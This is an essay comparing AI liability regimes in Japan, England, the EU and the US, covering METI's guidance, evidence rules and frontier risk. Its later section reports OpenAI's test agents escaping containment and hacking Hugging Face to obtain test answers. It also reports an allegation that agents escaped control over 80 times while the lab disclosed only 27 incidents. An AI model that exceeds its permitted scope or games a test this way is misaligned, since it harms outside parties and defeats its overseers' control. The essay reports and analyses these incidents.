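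The arrangement leaves a gap of almost a year between METI's guidance and the fuller account of agents. Meanwhile, a separate group of experts has been revising the guidelines' section on AI risks since August. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), the group has met three times and moved from a list of risks to a way of classifying them, but the officials running it withheld their papers each time. Firms can read the minutes but cannot check their plans against the drafts.

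Japan can revise this kind of document quickly. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government reviewed its AI Basic Plan, which guides its AI policy, about six months after adopting it in December 2025 because the technology had advanced so fast. But this speed leaves firms with more to follow. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes a system that relies mainly on soft law (non-binding documents) and lists 20 guidelines and similar texts from government bodies. Unlike a large company, a small one probably can't employ someone to track them all.

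METI does not appear to have revised the liability guidance since April, and the main follow-up has come from another part of the government. On 24 November 2026, a panel of 12 experts under University of Tokyo professor Joji Shishido began work on liability and compensation for AI agents. *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), a Jiji Press article, reports that current law does not make clear whether the user, the provider or the developer is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, wants a framework that avoids "a vacuum of responsibility".

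Shopping and travel are among the most ordinary tasks for an agent, but neither of the 2026 texts deals with them properly. METI concentrated on harm to third parties, and the English taskforce left out contracts formed by AI systems. The Japanese panel hopes to report as early as June 2027, 14 months after METI published. It is also considering which tasks legally reserved for licensed professionals AI may do, and it planned to settle its basic approach to regulation by the end of 2026, 日本時事新聞 reported. Because its job is to examine regulatory reform, it may conclude that Japan needs new law rather than a better interpretation of existing law.

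### England's broad definition

The English taskforce tried to keep its text from becoming outdated by defining AI through autonomy. The definition will still cover more capable systems, since they will generally be more autonomous, but it may not help anyone decide a case. The taskforce discusses agents that receive only a broad goal from a person, then work out and complete the smaller tasks themselves. Such agents, and groups of agents working together, may behave in ways that nobody intended. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce conceded tort law may need to develop for these cases. METI similarly admitted that agents are "difficult", and they are the systems changing fastest.

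The taskforce can leave this development to judges because negligence depends on what a defendant could foresee, and that can change without new guidance. In July 2026, the month the final statement came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Before then, a developer might have argued that nobody would expect agents to attack another company during a test. That argument is now much weaker, although no court has ruled on it. Developers' lawyers can see this without guidance, but they can't tell from the attack how much testing or monitoring would satisfy a court. Guidance could supply that kind of detail.

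### Counting in doublings

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a rough way to measure how much AI advances while legal questions are being settled. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

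METI's study group took a little under eight months from its first meeting to the finished guidance, which is about two doublings at that rate, so models could handle tasks about four times as long at the end as at the start. The English taskforce's 19 months amount to about five doublings, or a factor of more than 30.

However, the rate has not been constant. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or about seven months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. The table therefore uses both the latest rate and the older one.

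| Process | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI's guidance, first meeting to publication | Under 8 months | About 2 | About 1 |
| English legal statement, subcommittee to final text | 19 months | About 5 | About 3 |
| Revised EU directive, proposal to first products covered | 50 months | About 14 | About 8 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, crash to verdict | 75 months | About 21 | About 12 |

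The slower rate is more realistic for the two longest processes because the faster one did not apply in 2019 or 2022. The order is the same with either rate, since it depends only on calendar time.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

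A doubling is also not a fixed amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The length of a software task is not a measure of legal risk. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgment than at tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. Success in answering a worried customer or deciding whether to trust a web page may depend more on judgment than on the length of the task. The amount of harm also depends on what a company allows the system to do, so a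 weaker agent with a company credit card can do more harm than a stronger one that can only draft emails.

The comparison also makes the courts look slower than they can be, because the *Benavides* row includes years of gathering evidence and preparing for trial. Courts can answer a pure question of law much sooner. In *Garcia*, about seven months after the boy's mother sued, Judge Conway ruled on whether a chatbot app could be a product. METI took roughly as long. But a ruling that early cannot decide whether a company was careful enough, which is the question where AI's progress matters most.

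### Old accidents and new expectations

Supporters of the courts can reply that a late judgment can still be useful. METI itself based its account of substitutive AI on a 1993 judgment about cash machines, and the English taskforce used a 2002 asbestos case to think about opaque software. In both judgments, the judges gave a reason that lawyers could apply to a technology the court had never considered. By comparison, METI's example of a warehouse robot with a particular weight and speed may look dated within a few years.

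This is a good reply, but it applies only when a court, preferably an appeal court, gives reasons. The jury in *Benavides* assigned percentages of fault and sums of money without giving reasons. If the appeal decides only the size of the award, a lawsuit filed in 2021 will have produced no principle about driver-assistance software. Settlements provide even less guidance.

After a long delay, jurors may also judge a company by present standards, when they should ask what a careful company would have done at the time. Guidance does not create this problem. Tesla's supporters say this happened in the *Benavides* verdict, and the problem would be more serious in a trial held in 2032 over an AI agent released in 2026.

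Kaplow's work on retroactive laws suggests that hindsight is a fair basis for liability when it reveals a danger that already existed. If a government bans a product because it has discovered that the product is dangerous, earlier sales were probably dangerous too, and making the producer pay for them gives producers a reason to investigate dangers early. But if a pollutant becomes harmful only because farmers start growing a new crop that it damages, earlier releases did no harm, and there is no point in penalising them.

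The same distinction works for AI. Suppose a jury in 2032 learns that the 2026 agent ignored its instructions whenever a web page told it to, and that a week of testing would have revealed this. The fault existed in 2026, so the developer can't fairly complain that the jury is judging it in hindsight. But if the only known remedy is a monitoring technique invented in 2030, the developer could not have used it. Jurors who have relied on that technique for two years may find it hard to imagine not having it.

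A company that expects such treatment will try to protect itself. Kaplow notes that uncertainty about the negligence standard can lead people to take excessive care, because a little extra care may spare them very large damages. Great uncertainty can also lead people to take too little care, since precautions seem pointless if nobody can tell whether they will be enough. Excessive care might be welcome in a developer whose agents can break into other companies' computers, but it is less welcome in a hospital if it keeps a useful tool out of the wards.

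Dated guidance can help even after it has expired. A judge in 2032 could read Version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business to see what the Japanese government thought a careful firm should do in 2026. Without such a record, the judge would have to rely on the memories of experts hired by each side. The developer could use the document as evidence that nobody was recommending the newer monitoring technique in 2026. If the developer had skipped a precaution that the document listed, the claimant could use it to show that the precaution was already known.

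## Whose interests each route serves, and who can prove a case

A dated record of good practice can help either side at a later trial, so it matters to both sides who wrote it. Critics of guidance say the people who write it want AI adopted, while those whom AI will injure in the future cannot object because nobody yet knows who they are.

### A ministry that wants AI to spread

METI openly names promoting AI use as a purpose of its guidance, alongside the smooth resolution of cases in which AI causes damage. In closing remarks at the study group's last meeting, the ministry said it wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The remarks appear in Mizuho Research & Technologies' *令和7年度技術開発調査等推進事業（AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する調査研究及び研究会運営）調査報告書* (2026), a contractor's record of all four meetings.

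METI did consider injured people. Its *第1回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025), the slides for the study group's first meeting, listed long technical trials that delay compensation as a problem to solve.

None of the study group's ten members had a listed post at a consumer or victims' organisation, or at an AI company. The Consumer Affairs Agency, which only sent an observer, came closest to representing the public. METI could have included people from consumer organisations and AI companies. Two of the 16 members of the committee on the AI Guidelines for Business come from consumer organisations, and they sit alongside people from Fujitsu, IBM Japan and the AI firm Preferred Networks, according to *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (2026), a list from the government technology agency IPA.

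The discussion was not one-sided despite the missing seat. One comment at the third meeting was that calling every rare malfunction a defect would discourage developers, but several comments at the second meeting stressed that using AI changes a firm's duty of care without making it lighter. When officials' material on a later case seemed to excuse a landlord because nobody can see inside a screening system, a member objected that a firm relying on such a system should perhaps answer for whatever happens inside it. METI promised to reflect the objection, according to its *第4回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2026).

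A less successful suggestion at the fourth meeting was that a business using substitutive AI might still be liable for a wrong answer even if it had taken every possible care. METI's published analysis of the course subsidy case leaves this suggestion out. A victims' representative would probably have fought for it.

METI opened its public consultation on 18 February 2026. Its announcement of the final text mentions revisions "as necessary" but identifies neither the people who commented nor the changes. After the 2024 consultation on the AI Guidelines for Business, by contrast, METI and the communications ministry reported 3,506 comments from individuals and 441 from 47 organisations. The organisations included Google, Microsoft's Japanese company and Keidanren, the main business federation, as well as an association of consumer advisers and a group that campaigns against discrimination.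 The count does not show whose comments influenced the guidelines.

Businesses can also keep pressing their case through federations after a consultation closes, while future accident victims have no equivalent body. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), another business federation, raised METI's treatment of legal AI as assistive in its comments on the government's AI Basic Plan.

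The complaint about METI's procedure is therefore stronger than the complaint about its results. METI wrote the guidance without a victims' representative, but it still expects the lawyer who trusted invented precedents to pay, and probably the clothing company with the lookalike advertisement too.

### England's panel and its judge

The English taskforce also has an interest in promoting English law. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, from the barristers' chambers of one of the drafters, calls the taskforce an "industry-led" initiative to encourage the use of English law for technology. CMS describes the aim as making the UK a jurisdiction of choice for digital disputes. Companies can choose English law when they sign a contract, but a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot cannot choose which law governs the accident. The taskforce therefore has a reason to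 please those who can choose, and they usually want certainty, which need not mean low damages.

In England, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers put the claimants' side in its response to the consultation. Two of the main additions to the final text, on non-delegable duties and on harm with several causes, help claimants, while the addition on a claimant's own carelessness helps defendants. There is no evidence of which response, if any, prompted each change, but the consultation did not leave claimants worse off.

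The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, headed the civil side of the Court of Appeal as Master of the Rolls, and a dispute over the statement would probably end up in that court. 5RB lists two other judges, Richard Snowden and Antony Zacaroli, as members. A claimant who thinks the statement is wrong may therefore have to persuade colleagues of the judges who issued it.

Under English law, a judge must step aside if a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias. In *Locabail* (1999), the Court of Appeal said that a judge's lectures and articles would not ordinarily be a problem, but it set aside the decision of a part-time judge who had published strong criticism of insurers in injury cases. A cautious forecast by barristers is much closer to a lecture than to that criticism. It also makes no findings of fact, so it cannot prejudge whether a particular hospital was careless.

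The risk is greater on pure questions of law, such as whether standalone software is a product, because a trial judge may see little reason to reopen a point that such senior colleagues appear to have settled. Their seniority can also help claimants, because a lawyer who asks a court to relax the rules on causation can now cite a panel chaired by the Master of the Rolls, which said that a court might do so.

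### Which victims reach a court

Lawsuits also have a selection problem, because many injured people never sue. The best evidence comes from medicine. In a 1991 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Localio and colleagues compared malpractice claims with the hospital records of about 30,000 patients in New York. They identified 280 patients harmed by negligent care, and only 8 of them had made a claim.

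The rate may be even lower for AI, because many victims will not know that a system harmed them. Ishikawa, Sakurada and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*, summarise a METI case about software that sorts would-be tenants into "pass", "fail" and "human review required". A landlord rejects an applicant marked for human review, who suspects bias over a trait such as gender only after learning that a colleague with similar attributes passed. According to Mizuho Research & Technologies, the study group heard that such bias might come to light only through a whistleblower or a complaint on social media. It also heard that the same system could shut one person out of many homes if many landlords bought it.

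The amount at stake also affects which claims lawyers will take. American injury lawyers usually take a share of the award, often about a third, and get nothing if they lose. A lawyer can afford to pay experts in a case about a death, but not in one about a $2,000 course.

The defendant then chooses which cases to settle. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers found in 2009 that about two-thirds of civil cases in two American federal districts ended in settlement. The law professor Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that companies do not settle at random, because an organisation that is often in court cares about the legal rule as well as the money. The remaining judgments may therefore not be a fair sample.

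Suppose a chatbot company expects many similar claims. Losing a trial would cost it $1 million in damages and encourage further claims worth $20 million. Winning would discourage claims worth $10 million. If the claimant has a 60% chance of winning, a trial costs the company $8.6 million on average, so it will pay well over $1 million to settle. If the claimant has a 10% chance, a trial gains the company $6.9 million on average, so it will refuse to settle. Judges then see mostly weak claims, so the case law makes AI companies look more careful than they are.

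The pattern has exceptions. Law firms that bring many AI cases also choose the ones most likely to set favorable precedent. Companies sometimes misjudge their chances, as Tesla did when it turned down a settlement in *Benavides* and then lost. But *Garcia* did settle after the early rulings went against the company.

Guidance has the same bias, because METI and the English taskforce both reasoned from decided cases. Disputes that companies settled produced no judgment for either to cite.

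### How a patient would get the evidence

Suppose an AI tool misses a patient's tumour, and test records show that the developer knew of the weakness. The patient's chance of winning a lawsuit depends largely on whether the court sees those records.

| Legal system | How the patient gets the records | What happens if the company withholds or has lost them |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Asks the court to order production of identified documents | The court may accept the patient's account of a document, or of the disputed fact itself if other proof is extremely difficult |
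| England | Each side must normally disclose documents that hurt its own case | The court may draw inferences against the company, even if it was only careless about keeping records |
| United States (federal courts) | Broad requests for documents, and questions to employees under oath | The court can impose penalties, but may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them |
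| EU, under the revised Product Liability Directive | Shows that the claim is plausible, after which the court can order disclosure | The court presumes that the product was defective |

In Japan, METI expects companies to resist disclosure by pleading trade secrets. The exemption is not automatic, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a judge must weigh the harm of disclosure against the nature of the case and the need for the document as evidence. A badly injured patient with no other proof therefore has a reasonable argument for disclosure. The patient also has reason to sue the developer as well as the hospital. If a company outside the lawsuit defies an order, it faces only an administrative fine of at most ¥200,000, and the court cannot treat the patient's account as true because of the refusal.

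Japanese courts have sometimes eased the burden of proof by presuming negligence. In 1996 the Supreme Court presumed that a doctor who ignored the precautions in a drug's package insert, without good reason, had been negligent. In 1957 it let a patient infected by an injection win without proving whether the fluid or the needle was the cause. METI argues that these approaches "cannot be applied to AI cases as-is" because they are exceptions to the rule that the claimant proves the case. It accepts that courts might consider a presumption in exceptional circumstances, such as when life or health is at stake or the uncertainty is very high.

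The package-insert rule would probably transfer to AI most easily. A hospital that ignored the developer's written limits on an AI tool looks much like the doctor who ignored the insert. The rule would help the patient with the hidden test records less, since nobody has broken a published instruction.

Under a separate rule for machines, a court may presume a defect if something abnormal happens during normal use. It is plainly abnormal for a warehouse robot to swerve suddenly into a wall. But a robot that brakes late on a dusty floor may be working as its designers intended, and METI thinks the victim might have to prove otherwise. The study group concluded that courts need a doctrine that deals directly with technical complexity.

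Under the EU directive, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely but still has excessive difficulty proving them after disclosure because the technology is so complex. The company can try to rebut the presumption. The rule covers only claims under the directive, so the rejected tenant cannot use it.

American disclosure gives the patient the most material, but it is also the most expensive. Lawyers may have to search millions of messages and hire experts to interpret them, and each side normally pays its own costs even if it wins. Disclosure also depends on what the company can find. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert for the victims in *Benavides* recovered crash data from the car after Tesla had said it did not have the data. An English patient pays less for a failed claim, because injury claimants who lose usually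 do not have to pay the other side's costs. Customers who lost only money generally lack that protection.

### When the proof is only a percentage

Even after full disclosure, the patient may have only statistics. METI gives the example of a firm that should have used an AI inspection system that detects 90% of foreign objects but used one that detects 70%, and the system missed an object that injured somebody. The detection rates alone can't establish whether the better system would have caught that object.

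Out of 100 such objects, the weaker system misses 30 and the better one misses 10. The better system would therefore have caught at least 20 of those 30, so the chance that it would have prevented this injury is at least two in three. That appears to meet the English test of more likely than not, though English judges are wary of relying on bare statistics. Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability", which is harder to show, so the victim might get nothing there.

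METI describes a compromise from lawsuits over Minamata disease, which is mercury poisoning caused by industrial pollution. In 1994 the Osaka District Court sorted some claimants into four levels of probability, from 15% to 40%, and awarded each that percentage of a base amount. METI thinks this approach has limited scope because it came from pollution cases in which medicine could not give a clear answer. But the study group did not rule it out where a system's statistical behaviour is the only clue. The inspection victim would then get at least two-thirds of the damages. That seems fairer than awarding nothing, and it would make firms pay for roughly the harm that their choice of system causes.

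### Paying to keep the records closed

The study group's most serious worry about evidence was that if companies would rather lose or settle than show their records, nobody would collect the information needed to make AI safer. A comment at the group's second meeting raised this concern, and METI kept it in the published guidance.

The developer can have a financial incentive to refuse a court order to disclose its test records. Suppose the patient claims ¥50 million and the records would help 200 other patients bring similar claims. Disclosure could cost the developer ¥10 billion, while refusing would cost it ¥50 million at most, because the court can do little more than accept the patient's account. The patient gets paid, but the tool stays in use with the same weakness.

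The EU's presumption of defect has the same flaw, since a company can accept the presumption and pay. American judges can punish a refusal to disclose evidence more severely, but they often let companies mark documents as confidential, and a settlement may require the claimant's lawyers to return them. A rule can therefore be fair to the claimant without informing later patients.

Secrecy is easier to manage if a company trusts the court to protect its documents. Japanese judges can already inspect a disputed document in private to decide whether it is exempt from disclosure. In patent cases they can also show it to the other side's lawyers, who can face criminal penalties for leaking it. A member of the study group suggested considering similar legislation for AI cases, and Otsuka, the chair, called the point important. METI's published discussion of document orders leaves out the suggestion.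 That is consistent with guidance that only interprets existing law, which could not supply the remedy the group had found.

Private inspection would help the patient and the judge, but not the public. For the public, METI points to regulators collecting information, which also happens outside civil lawsuits. METI suggests that experts could settle some technical disputes through arbitration or mediation, but this would probably make the problem worse, because those procedures are usually confidential.

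Guidance can still help make records available before an accident happens. A ministry could advise hospitals to buy diagnostic AI only from suppliers that keep logs and test results and hand them over after an injury. Such advice could influence the standard of care and would be especially useful against foreign developers. METI thinks Japanese courts can usually hear a claim over harm suffered in Japan and apply Japanese law, but getting documents from a company with no office in Japan is much harder. A court could order a hospital in Osaka to produce the logs it already holds, although the hospital might prefer to settle.

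## Does either route reach frontier AI risks?

Unlike the patient with the missed tumour, who can sue a hospital that can pay for the loss, people harmed by frontier AI may have no one to sue or no one who can pay. The harm may come from a model that no customer has bought, fall on people who never learn which system caused it, or cost more than the developer is worth. The closest thing to a real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

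### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks, in a testing environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, the models had instructions to hack but none to leave the test or break into another company. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI worked out only days later that its own tests were the source.

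The damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and concluded that they had broken in to try to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

This is an unusually easy case for liability law. OpenAI both built and ran the models, so there is no supply chain to argue over. The victim is known, and OpenAI can afford to cover the loss. Much of the evidence is already public because OpenAI and METR have each published a report on the incident. A route that cannot settle liability for the Hugging Face incident is unlikely to settle it for an attack with an unknown source and thousands of victims.

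### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

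The other claim is public nuisance, which means interference with a right that a whole community shares. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta applies the idea to how OpenAI develops models, which he says could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

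The most serious allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but told the public about only 27 of these incidents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying in a statement that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The total is a poor measure of harm, because an agent can ignore its instructions without affecting anybody outside the company. The gap between the two numbers matters more, because outsiders cannot learn from incidents they have never heard of.

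Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. The state also asks for the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to consumers as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $300 million against Johnson & Johnson that were calculated this way.

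OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The company also promised to work with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

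This reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it hurts the company on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that every lab has identified.

The nuisance claim also qualifies the complaint that courts can act only after somebody has suffered harm. Hugging Face's loss is Bonta's main evidence, but the orders would govern OpenAI's future conduct. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance applies. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for a nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance to the sale of a lawful product. The California decision is the relevant one for Bonta, but lead paint stays on the walls of particular houses, and it will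 be harder to persuade a judge that a company's testing practices are a nuisance in the same sense.

### The claim nobody has brought

The Unfair Competition Law does not provide for damages, so even a complete victory for California would not cover Hugging Face's costs. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim, probably in negligence, and it does not appear to have done so.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces (records of what the agents did) and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes the demand for the traces as part of a call for "radical transparency" by Clement Delangue, the chief executive.

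Hugging Face has ordinary reasons not to sue. A case could take years and would probably recover much less than $100 million, since the company stopped the attack quickly. Its losses were probably mostly financial, such as staff time spent investigating and making repairs, so the economic loss rule that divides American courts over construction defects could defeat a negligence claim. Hugging Face might argue that the agents damaged its property by tampering with its servers, but it would be paying to litigate a new point of law.

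Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, or causing such access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST is not seeking damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

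LASST was not the target of the attack, so it has to show its own injury. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. This argument is plausible because the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it complains about.

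In early August, 15 state attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the intrusion and said it may have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

None of these suits seeks compensation for the victim of the attack. One of them may produce an important ruling on deception, nuisance or hacking. But later victims would most need a ruling on how much care a frontier developer owes to strangers whose systems its agents might attack, and nobody has asked a judge for one.

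### Who knew about the hacking?

The hacking claim avoids the question of whether OpenAI took enough care, but it raises the question of whether anyone acted knowingly. California's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission, and the federal law requires intent. LASST argues both that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". LASST also relies on AB 316, but that law only stops OpenAI from blaming the AI's autonomy, so LASST still has to prove that somebody acted knowingly.

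METR's report, which LASST cites, found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that in an email, it would be strong evidence against the company, because the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in their work. An AI model is not an employee, and no court appears to have decided whether its written reasoning can count as a company's knowledge.

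Willful blindness is the safer argument. It usually means that a person strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. According to the complaint, OpenAI took part of its testing system offline on 5 July because agents had compromised it, then resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 10 and 11 July. This is good evidence that OpenAI had a warning, but weaker evidence that anybody there suspected an attack on another company. A negligence claim would need only the warning, so the lack of one matters a great deal. The Hawley-Murphy bill would bring the hacking law closer to negligence by making it matter whether a developer should have known what its agent could do.

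### A test with no customer

Japan's guidance is of little help to Hugging Face, although Japanese law might help more. METI's cases involve a firm that supplies an AI system, a business that uses it and a third party that suffers damage. In July OpenAI was both supplier and user, and it was testing the models, not selling them. METI's question of whether the supplier offers the AI as a substitute for human judgment therefore cannot be answered here.

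A Japanese judge could still use METI's reasoning. A competent human tester would not break into a stranger's servers to finish an exercise, so the agents were not safe enough to replace one. They would count as assistive, and OpenAI would owe the same care as if its own staff had run the exercise. That result is sensible, but the usual duty with assistive AI is to check its output, which is unworkable when 700 agents are working at once. OpenAI needed to contain and monitor them. METI left the details of such precautions for agents to other documents.

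METI also left out open-source AI and cases in which the developer, provider and business user are three separate firms, and both omissions matter for frontier risk.

Suppose a criminal downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. METI expects a developer to explain the system's limits, warn about its risks and keep it up to date. These duties protect the public when the user wants the system to work properly. But a warning would not stop the criminal, and the developer cannot update or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. The main question is whether the developer should have released the model in that form.

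The three-firm problem could arise without any criminal. A lab builds a model, a second firm turns it into an agent for testing security, and a bank runs the agent on its own network. The agent goes beyond that network and damages systems at the bank's payroll company. The bank says the agent firm should have built in limits, the agent firm says only the lab could have made the model obey them, and the lab says it never chose the task. METI warned that its hypothetical cases were relatively simple, and the payroll company would find no answer in them about who is liable.

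### Knives and sources of danger

England's legal statement deals with frontier risk more directly, though within limits. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce restricted it to "non-deliberate AI harms", which excludes a claim against the criminal who attacked the hospital. That claim is legally simple but usually worthless, because the attacker is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The hospital would want to sue the developer instead, and the statement covers that claim because the developer's part in the harm was not deliberate.

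English law does not normally hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong. One exception is where the defendant created the "source of danger" that the wrongdoer used. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks it is "not impossible" that a developer could be liable on this basis if it built a model without suitable safeguards and knew that the model could cause certain kinds of harm in the wrong hands. The taskforce expects such cases to be rare, with more extreme circumstances needed for more general-purpose systems.

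The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows some customers will commit violent crimes but is not liable for them. A&O Shearman doubt the analogy because the misuse of an AI model can do far more serious and widespread damage. They also cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of care after selling a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably end up in Bangladeshi yards with dangerous working practices.

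The analogy is also weak because a knife manufacturer cannot see what happens to a knife after the sale, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see the conversations and close the account. The taskforce partly allows for this in its view, quoted by Pinsent Masons, that a developer may be liable if it was able to stop the misuse but "failed to do so when it should have done". British Columbia is testing a similar idea in a San Francisco federal court, where it alleges that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting by reporting the shooter's activity on ChatGPT to the police. The analogy fits better for a model that anyone can download, because the developer has less control over how it is used, but the difference in the scale of possible damage remains.

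The number of people a frontier model could harm may make it harder for victims to win in court. A&O Shearman point out that English judges are reluctant to recognise a duty of care to an indeterminate class of people. A firm that makes scan-reading software endangers the patients whose scans it reads, but a developer whose model could help someone attack any hospital, bank or power station endangers almost everybody. One victim would therefore find it harder to show that the developer owed them a duty in particular. A&O Shearman think liability will be very rare for this reason.

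The taskforce is much firmer about harm an AI causes by acting autonomously. It expects the developer or business user to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* applies this to Hugging Face and concludes that courts are unlikely to accept the argument that "the AI did it". That seems right, because the models had instructions to hack, and an earlier failure had already shown that the testing system could not contain them, if LASST's complaint is accurate. An English court would probably find this kind of act foreseeable, but Hugging Face would still have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss.

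Of the existing routes, England's forecast therefore comes closest to an answer for Hugging Face. It gives little hope to the hospital.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

No reading of the law can make a developer pay more in damages than it owns, so liability can cover only part of a very large harm. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans to run a system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to other people is $100 billion. If the disaster happens, the victims can recover at most the firm's $100 billion, so its expected payment is 1% of that, or $1 billion. The firm therefore faces one hundredth of the risk it creates.

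The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Liability works normally until the harm reaches the value of the firm, and any harm beyond that costs the firm nothing.

| Harm if the disaster happens (1% chance) | Expected harm to others | Expected payment by a $100 billion firm | Share of the risk the firm faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | All of it |
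| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | All of it |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | A tenth |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | A hundredth |

These figures overstate what the firm could pay, because much of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make. Those expectations would collapse after a disaster, so the victims might share much less than $100 billion.

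Suppose the firm could remove the $10 trillion risk by spending $5 billion on safety. Everybody else would gain $100 billion, but the firm would save only $1 billion in expected payments. A firm that cared only about money would refuse. Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that liability is the best guarantee of safety is weakest for risks this large, where safety matters most.

Strict liability does not solve the problem, and in some cases it works less well than negligence. Suppose a precaution costs $800 million and halves the chance of disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, a firm that took the precaution would still face an expected payment of $500 million, for a total of $1.3 billion. Without the precaution, its expected payment would be $1 billion, so it would not take it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so it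 would be worth spending $800 million to avoid an expected payment of $1 billion.

This depends on whether a court can identify the precaution and find the firm careless for not taking it. Weil argues for strict liability on the grounds that courts often can't. For the very largest harms, though, a negligence rule may give the firm a better reason to be careful than strict liability would, if the precaution is known. Neither rule would make the firm spend more than $1 billion.

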